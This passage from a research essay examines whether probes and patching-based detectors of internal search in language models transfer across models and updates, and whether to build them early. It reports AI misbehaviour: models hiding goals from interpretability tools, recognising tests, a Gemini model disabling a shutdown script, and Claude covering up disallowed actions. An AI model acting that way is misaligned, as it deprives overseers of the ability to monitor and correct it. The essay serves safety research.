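A probe at the line break can do well simply because every position carries some information about upcoming words. Ma and Rui therefore compared it with a probe at the first word of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme. If the model prepares the rhyme at the line break, the probe there should do better despite the greater distance. The probe at the line break did better in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the two positions rose from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter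 model to 38 points in the 27-billion-parameter one. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models had no clear gap.

In the couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the models were representing something specific to the couplets.

For the patching test, the researchers wrote pairs of first lines that differed in their last word. One pair was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear" at the end. The test then had four steps:

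1. Run the model on the line that ends in "fear" and save its activations at the line break in one layer.
2. Run it on the line that ends in "fright", but replace the activations at that position and layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the model write the second line, 20 times for each pair.
4. Count how often the second line rhymes with "fear".

They repeated this at every layer, and also at the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the last word was very effective in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Replacing those at the line break became effective at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines had the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, replacing the activations at the last word worked in every layer, while replacing those at the line break had almost no effect in any layer.

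The table shows how often the rhyme changed when the researchers patched all layers at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui traced the transfer of rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect. To test whether the five heads together carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break, they changed only the last word, saved the heads' output at the line break, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the layer where that worked best. The same test with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

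The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them. A separate steering experiment with more data showed the same pattern for the largest model in each family, so the difference between the models is probably real. But the patched activations might contain only the sound that the next line should end with, not a word the model has already chosen. Ma and Rui also leave open whether Gemma normally reads this information at the line break or responds to it only when somebody inserts it. Neither test checked whether the model compares possible rhymes.

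### What a detector fixed to one position would report

Suppose researchers developed a probe for the line break on Gemma-3-27B and confirmed by patching that the model uses the information there. The same kind of probe trained on Qwen3-32B would also detect rhyme information at the line break, and they would interpret it as a plan. They would be wrong about what drives the output, because Qwen3-32B depends on the last word of the first line. This fits the circuit Hanna and Ameisen traced in a smaller Qwen-3 model, which attends to that word near the end of the second line.

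A detector that patched the line break could lead researchers to make the opposite mistake. It would correctly show that Qwen3-32B does not use the rhyme information there, but researchers could easily conclude that the model does not use the first line's rhyme until the end of the second line. The test cannot show that, because it does not examine the first line's last word.

If the researchers had started with small models, they would have learned to look for rhyme information at the last word and ignore the line break. That would have worked for Gemma-3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-27B, it would have missed the rhyme information in every layer after it moves from the last word to the line break.

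In Gemma-3, the probes' advantage at the line break grew steadily with model size, but the effect of patching there went from nothing at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. A researcher watching for late emergence through probe scores alone would have seen gradual progress and missed an abrupt change in what the model used. Size alone cannot explain this change, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and does not show it. Ma and Rui do not know what sets Gemma-3-27B apart.

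Even the line break is tokenized differently across model families. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma-3 splits them into two. A detector that reads the second-to-last token of the first line would therefore get the rhyme word in Qwen3 but the comma in Gemma-3, where patching had almost no effect.

A better detector would include a rule for finding where to look, such as "patch every position and layer, and choose the one with the largest effect". The rule could carry over to a new model even if the position and layer it chose did not.

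### Similar circuits in different positions

Some evidence suggests that the algorithm is more likely to carry over to a new model than its location. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many stages of training.

In one task, a sentence named two people, repeated one of the names and broke off where the other name belonged. An example of this kind is "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", which should end with "Anna". The Pythia models solved the task in much the same way whatever their size. Some attention heads reduced the probability of the repeated name, and others copied the remaining one. The heads that did this could change during training while the algorithm stayed the same, and larger models used more components.

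This is encouraging for researchers who study small models, but nearly all of the models could do the tasks. So the study could not show whether a small model could be used to anticipate a mechanism that only a larger one has.

It is also unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests several ways two circuits might be similar: they might do the same job, occupy similar positions, form at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. A finding can carry over in one of these respects but not in others.

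Trott tested two of them on attention heads that look at the previous token, a simple job that helps with many kinds of text. For each of four small Pythia models, he compared nine copies that differed only in their random starting parameters. The heads appeared at about the same time in every copy, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied considerably more.

For a search detector, this suggests recording when a mechanism forms and what it connects to, as well as which layer it is in. If search reliably forms after some simpler component, researchers could look for that component first, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

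### Moving a probe to another model

A probe is a direction in one model's activations, and the same direction usually means nothing in another model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activation vectors of the same length, so a probe from one can run unchanged on the other, but it does no better than chance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports this failure and much better results from describing activations in a way that both models share.

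They chose a few hundred example texts as landmarks, called anchors, and ran them through each model. They then described any new text x by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right).$$

Here a_i is the i-th anchor, and g joins the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. A probe trained on these lists can transfer to another model without new labels, and nobody has to choose a layer.

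On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.948 when applied to one with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model itself reached 0.960. The small model's probe reached only 0.682 on the small model. A signal that is faint in a small model may therefore still be enough to train a probe for a much larger one, which would help in developing detectors early.

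Other probes did not carry over. Bakker and Louizos trained some to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, whether the answer would be correct. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS therefore contained the information, but in a form the transferred probe could not use. Probes for the knowledge questions worked well on the same model, so success on one task did not predict success on another. GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks. This design may have contributed to the failure, although the model's training also differed.

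Another approach is to learn a translation between two models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a simple map,

$$h_{\text{large}}\approx h_{\text{small}}P+b,$$

where the matrix P and the vector b are learned from ordinary text that both models have read. They tried it on pairs of models from the same family. A probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on one with 160 million as a probe trained there. Directions that made Gemma-2 answer in another language also transferred from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion one, but they worked well for some languages and badly for others.

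This method can miss search that emerges only later. The small model's activation vectors have fewer dimensions, so the map covers only part of the larger model's activation space. If the larger model represents its search in the rest of that space, no probe from the small model can detect it, however good the translation is.

*Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transferred between model families with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.98, but all the lies in that test came from the same role-play template. Transfer was less reliable when the template also changed, because the probes had partly learned the structure of the prompts.

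### Updates to the same model

A detector should be most likely to work on a model's direct successors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four base models and two successors of each, a chat model and a model that had learned to reason from text written by a stronger model. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.027 on the original set of prompts.

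Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models before and after routine updates. Storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely harmed the probes much, but after fine-tuning, their AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Across all the updates, Duan's probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, but the probes for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them had one in only 8%. Those second probes used XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used for training. So when one kind of probe holds up after an update, that is little evidence that another kind will, even on the same model.

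Duan could repair most of the damage by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the original probe. In a follow-up test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The repair works because the old version is still available and already contains the signal. If a model started to search only after the update, the old version would contain no search signal to map back to.

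### Carrying over the recipe

Developers can also discard the old probe and train a new one for each model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether they could predict how well this would work. They trained probes on 20 models from five families for six tasks, including recognising false statements and harmful requests, with up to a million labels per task. With plenty of labels, the probe's error, which is 1 minus its AUC, followed a power law:

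$$E(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

How a probe's error changes with the number of parameters in the model depends on the model family, the task and the type of probe. For probes detecting false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, each doubling in model size reduced the error by about 14%. Predictions based on smaller models came within 0.02 of the error on the next larger model in 72% of cases. Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. To get halfway from guessing to its best performance, a probe needed about 8,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and about 240 on the 72-billion-parameter model.

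The recipe for training a probe carries over more predictably than the trained probe does, but it requires labels for the new model. Researchers can use the same labels for false statements or harmful requests with every model because those labels depend on the text, but they can't label search from a puzzle's text because whether search occurs depends on the model. Wu and Wei's results would apply to a search detector only if researchers had another way to tell when a new model is searching.

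### A good score can still produce bad alarms

The AUC measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones and doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector needs a threshold to classify a prompt. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from another collection, because those prompts scored lower overall.

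Changing the model also increased false positives. On the original models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sounded harmful but were not. On the successors that had learned to reason, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUC hardly changed.

A shift like this matters most when the thing a detector looks for is rare. Suppose developers test 2,000 models, 100 of which (5%) search internally. Their detector catches 90% of the models that search and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. That gives 90 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 49% of its alarms are correct.

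Now suppose the same detector performs worse on a new generation of models, catching 60% of those that search and raising false alarms on 20% of the rest. If 5% still search, it raises 60 correct alarms and 380 false ones, and only 14% of its alarms are right. The general formula is

$$P(\text{search}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f},$$

where p is the share of models that search, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example, the increase in false alarms does more of the damage than the fall in detections. If only the detection rate had fallen, 39% of the alarms would still have been right.

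Without these percentages, the developers would see only that alarms had risen from 185 to 440, and might conclude that search had become more common. To learn that it had not, they would need to measure the detector's error rates on new-generation models whose internal workings they already understood.

### A test of transfer worth trusting

To find out whether a detector transfers, researchers should finalize the whole method on small models and then test it once on larger and differently trained ones. If they adjust the layer or the threshold after seeing the results, they have developed a new detector and need new models to test it on.

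Some of the probe studies already follow part of this procedure. Bakker and Louizos chose their probes before they scored them on outside model families. Duan decided in advance how large a drop would count as a failure, and Wu and Wei recorded each prediction before they measured the larger model. A test for a search detector could combine these precautions:

1. Write down all five parts of the detector, including a rule for finding the right layer and position in an unfamiliar model.
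2. Collect test models that differ from the small ones in known ways. Some should be larger, some should have different training, and some should have a different architecture.
3. Include models that search and close matches that do not, and keep the labels from the people who run the detector.
4. Run it once and report the detection and false-alarm rates separately for each kind of difference.
5. Only then look for the cause of any failure, for example by training a new probe to see whether the information was present.

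The close matches matter because a detector can succeed by recognising something other than search. The fixed-token models that Aswal and colleagues trained would be useful here, since they show the same apparent search pattern as COCONUT without its loop. For the positive cases, researchers could train new Sokoban networks of different sizes and inspect them directly to confirm that competing routes suppress one another.

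Large language models are harder to include because nobody has reliable labels for them. Researchers could instead test a detector's predictions about them. If the detector identifies two plans and indicates that the model ranks one higher, blocking that plan should make the model switch to the other. A wrong prediction would count against the detector even if nobody knew how the model worked. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, because a heuristic might produce the same second choice.

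The test also needs a lot of models. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent models that do not search, the highest false-alarm rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

$$f_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 20 models, a rate of about 15% would still be possible. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 models, and more if some are different sizes of the same model, because those are not fully independent. Researchers can train 60 Sokoban networks, but there are far fewer independent families of large language models.

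Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of difference between models that the test included, and it would not cover a model that deliberately concealed its plans. In the Gemma-3 family, for example, researchers who developed a method on the 1-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 4- and 12-billion ones would have found good support for ignoring the line break, but that conclusion would have been wrong for the next model in the family.

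## Building detectors before search appears, or waiting for better models

Researchers can only test a detector on models that exist, so they can't find out now whether it will recognise search in a much more capable one. They can either build detectors anyway, or work on problems that present models have and return to search when a frontier model shows clear signs of it.

### Catching search as it forms

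A model that searches well and knows about interpretability tools might learn to hide its goal from them. If developers ran a detector throughout training, they might find the goal before the model could hide it. They could then resume from a copy saved earlier in the run, with changes to the training, which would take less compute than starting again. They would need a working detector before the run began to do this.

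Frequent checks on a large model would be expensive, and they would help only if the detector recognised search in an early form. Restarting runs also has a side effect. Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad goal, and the detector misses one in ten of these but never raises a false alarm. If developers restart every run that sets it off, the chance that their final model has a bad goal is

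$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5}\approx 0.09.$$

This is much better than 0.5, but the detector can't detect any of the bad goals that remain. Developers would make this worse by training the model to score well on the detector, because that would reward hiding a goal as much as changing it. They would need a second detector that works differently and isn't used in training.

### What a finding would be worth

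If researchers found general-purpose search in a language model, they would know that the risk Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 was no longer hypothetical. They would also have a naturally occurring example to study, so many of the doubts about stand-ins would not apply.

The specimen may matter less as a warning than it once did, because the behaviour of frontier models is now a more alarming one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A circuit diagram is unlikely to persuade anyone who finds these incidents unimportant. The specimen would still be valuable, because a record of what a model did can't show whether it compared several plans first.

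Finding that a model does not search could also be useful. Such a model would probably be worse at planning a deception in its activations, and at pursuing a goal in unfamiliar situations. But the strength of this evidence depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model searches, and the detector raises false alarms on 5% of models that don't. If it catches 80% of models that search and finds nothing in this one, the chance that the model searches falls to about 17%. If it catches only 40%, the chance falls to about 39%. Nobody knows these rates for language models, and measuring them would require early work on models that researchers already understand.

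### Partial tools and slow progress

A partial search detector may still be useful. If it finds one substep of search, such as evaluating options, it could help researchers find the other substeps. Even if it only shows which options a model is considering, it could reveal that one of them is to deceive the user.

An experiment on written reasoning suggests that such substeps can exist before a model makes much use of them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin that compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked. The base model could also backtrack fairly well when it was made to continue from "Wait". The researchers then had the base model write the text and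 used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use an ability it largely had already. The same may be true of search in the activations, but this experiment can't show that. Hanna and Ameisen's results on "an accountant" come closer, since the planning features were present in mid-sized models but often didn't activate.

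Partial tools have already helped in safety work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool, which describes activations in words, in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The objection is fair for search, because a description that mentions two plans would not prove that the model compared them. Researchers would have to confirm the comparison by intervening on the plans.

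Another reason to start early is that researchers take years to learn which methods work. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed the activations, but no one knew how much accuracy was enough. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better in unfamiliar situations, but the probes mostly did not. The researchers think they would have progressed much faster if they had used such tests from the start. A team that began work only after search had appeared might make similar mistakes, with less time to correct them.

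However, Jenner found look-ahead in Leela within a few months as a newcomer, though he used probes and activation patching, which other people had spent years developing. This suggests that newcomers can learn quickly once general tools exist, and that preparing specifically for search may be less urgent than improving those tools.

### What researchers could gain by waiting

A detector can become obsolete along with the kind of model it was built for. Nanda and colleagues consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of text. But in late 2025 they were too unsure what such models would look like to study the problem productively. More generally, they advise that researchers should usually wait for more capable models when the best available test is a very poor substitute for the real problem.

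Looped models have since become easier to obtain, and GPT-6 Astra may be one of them. That weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it. Huginn, COCONUT and Ouro differ so much that a tool built for one may not work on the others, and developers could still settle on a different design.

Later models may also be better for studying internal search. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a useful precedent. Researchers had discussed it for years but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. Then Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. This reduced the model's evaluation awareness, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

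Nanda and colleagues say the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, which would have directly caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt it did. They add that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the effort that had gone into them.

The precedent supports waiting, because the problem became much easier to study once a model had it, and elaborate preparation proved unnecessary. It also supports early work, because steering was ready to use when the problem arose. Search would probably be harder to isolate by contrasting prompts. Researchers can easily write two prompts that differ mainly in whether they look like a test, but a puzzle that requires search would probably also differ in difficulty from one that doesn't, and the steering vector might capture difficulty instead of search.

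Present models may also be poor subjects for studying bad goals. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on mesa-optimizers and now works at Anthropic, considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). If he is right on both counts, researchers could examine today's models thoroughly without finding the kind of goal they most need to recognise.

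The most basic objection to early work is that search may never have a goal that researchers can separate from it. A model might score its options differently in each situation, as Shah's picture of specialised heuristics suggests. Finding the search would then not reveal the model's general goal, and researchers would have nothing to retarget. Jenner doubts that Leela has a separate goal, and some of those who have tried to define search for this purpose now doubt that it is worth looking for.

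They could still read individual plans, which might be enough to stop a harmful one. Researchers can also begin to investigate now whether goals are separable, using networks whose search they understand. In the Sokoban network, for example, the preference for short routes is not separable, because it comes from the way the network's paths grow.

### Leaving the work to AI researchers

If AI systems will soon do interpretability research, work that takes a lot of human effort now may take much less later. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest estimates of how much research its agents can do. According to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026), in October 2026 the agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight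 hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also depended on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. A search detector would need both kinds of work, since developers would want to run it during training and after release.

OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that such a system could also do safety research. For now, people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Coding agents also cost up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, according to Udinmwen (2026) in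 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, one at a time. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used its scores on public benchmarks to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods. Starting from a human researcher's idea did not help the agents.

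The agents could improve by trial and error because they could use the benchmarks to check whether a method worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner contrast this with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not disclose, where people checking an AI researcher's work could miss its mistakes. Detecting search in a language model is currently one of these hard tasks, because there are no reliable labels. An agent told to build a search detector might instead build one that recognises difficult puzzles, and nobody could tell.

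The prospect of AI agents that can do research is therefore a good reason to postpone some of the work, but not all of it. Human researchers could leave future agents to try hundreds of detector designs, and concentrate now on what the agents would need to compare those designs: networks known to perform search, closely matched networks that don't, and tests of whether detectors work on models kept hidden during development. These would take a long time to get right, and would remain useful whoever built the detectors.

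AI agents that speed up safety research also help developers build more capable models, so the period between the first signs of search and dangerous search might shrink. If it shrank as fast as the research sped up, researchers would gain nothing by waiting.

### Theory first

John Wentworth tries to work out what capable systems should contain before looking for it. His proposal to retarget the search assumes that training will produce a search process that can be given many different goals, and that the network will represent the things people care about in a form that researchers can find.

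Theoretical work has an advantage if search emerges late, because it doesn't need a model that searches. A property that every efficient search must have would also hold for search in an architecture nobody has invented yet, whereas the best layer for a probe may change with the next model.

The drawback is that a theory can stay wrong for a long time if nothing tests it. Colognese and Jose thought through simple maze networks and learned that the properties behind their goal detector were too weak, which suggests that even a theory-first plan benefits from present models. The Qwen-3 results similarly test Wentworth's expectation of one compact routine.

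### Testing methods on present models

Nanda's team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. It now regards that as one bet among several, and wants most additional researchers to work on problems more directly connected to safety. The team recommends that a project have a long-term aim and a *proxy task*, a test on present models that measures progress towards it. For instance, if the aim is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be a blind audit like the one Marks and colleagues ran.

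Nanda and colleagues use present models partly because these models show hints of scheming, evaluation awareness and reward hacking that earlier ones did not, so there is more to study. The team also takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within two to five years, in which case the first truly dangerous systems would probably resemble current language models. If the technology changes instead, researchers used to studying the newest models can adapt.

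Even so, they don't expect many facts about today's models to be directly useful later. When a model is far from the systems of concern, researchers mostly learn which methods work. This fits the evidence on rhymes, where patching was useful in every model family but the best position to patch differed.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This could have been a sign of a self-preservation goal. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the task or the shutdown had priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

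Work on tiny language models, toy networks and models with implanted behaviour has to meet a higher standard in this programme, because researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that won't generalise. Another study of a Sokoban network would need to explain convincingly how it would help with frontier models. Using the network to measure a detector's error rate would probably qualify, but describing the network's algorithm in more detail might not.

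In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that these could greatly reduce the risks from AI even if they never "solve" alignment. Members of the team disagree with one another about how much undirected research the field needs, but the team thinks there is already more than enough of it relative to its value.

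*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. It points to progress in finding simpler, more faithful circuits, and argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. That would matter for detecting search, which behaviour alone can't reveal.

Proxy tasks are also especially weak tests when the problem has yet to appear. If present models do most of their searching in the text they write, reading that text will beat almost any search detector on almost any present task. Researchers who keep only the methods that win such comparisons would drop the detector shortly before they needed it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related complaint that interpretability has to compete with methods that avoid the extra work of examining a model's internals.

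The programme allows a partial remedy, because a proxy task can include artificial restrictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest simulating work on a superhuman AI by letting only a weaker model, not the researchers, read a model's outputs. A test for search detectors could similarly forbid written reasoning for both the model solving the problem and the people investigating it. The detector would then have to predict something that researchers can check, such as which move a chess-playing model will choose if they block its first plan.

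### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. It used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that it was focusing more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

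One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative, in Claude models as well as in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to explain past incidents, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, developers need ways to read it, whether it consists of search, look-ahead or a long chain of recalled facts. This is a reason to build tools now that does not depend on predicting when search will appear. Such a monitor might detect a plan without determining how the model arrived at it. But a schedule of 6 to 18 months favours problems that present models have, so the team may do little work specifically on search unless one of its investigations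 finds it.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple model makes it easier to see where these positions differ. Early work on a detector is worth its cost c if

$$p\times q\times G>c.$$

Suppose p is the chance that dangerous search eventually appears, and q is the chance that the detector transfers to the system in which that search appears. G is what developers gain from having the detector early instead of starting late, and c is what they give up to build it early, measured in the same units. With invented values of 0.5 for p, 100 for G and 5 for c, the expected gain is 50q, so early work is worthwhile if q is more than 0.1.

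Even a detector that will probably fail can therefore be worth building if the gain is large compared with the cost. But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI researchers could build an equally good detector soon after search appeared, G might be only 20, and q would have to be more than 0.5. The same threshold applies if G stays at 100 but p is only 0.1, as someone who shares Shah's doubts might believe.

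The formula also leaves out several things that could matter as much as those it includes:

| What the simple model omits | Example | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | | 0.10 |
| Lessons from a detector that fails to transfer | Worth 5 | 0.05 |
| Uses for the detector on present models | Worth 4 | 0.02 |
| False confidence in a detector that fails | Costs 10 | 0.18 |
| Another project that costs the same | Net gain of 10 | 0.30 |

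Each row changes one thing and keeps the original numbers for the rest. The lessons and the false confidence count only if search appears and the detector fails. The uses on present models count in every case, so they lower the threshold much more. They are also the main attraction of the programmes at DeepMind and Anthropic. The other project raises the threshold the most. Early work on search can be worth more than it costs and still be a worse use of the money than, for example, better monitoring of written reasoning.

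Also, p and q are not independent. If search emerges gradually in models like today's, a detector built now has a good chance of transferring. If search appears abruptly in a new architecture, the detector is much less likely to transfer, and an early warning would be worth more. Multiplying an average q by an average G would then overstate the value of early work, because the detector would tend to fail in the cases where it mattered most.

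Researchers also don't have to commit to the whole project at once. Suppose they think q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.02, so that it averages 0.16. If they go ahead now, their expected net gain is 50 × 0.16 − 5 = 3. Now suppose that a small transfer test would tell them which value is right, but would reduce their net gain by 1. They would go ahead and gain 10 if q is 0.3, and stop if it is 0.02. Their expected net gain would be 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, which is more than 3, so they should run the test first.
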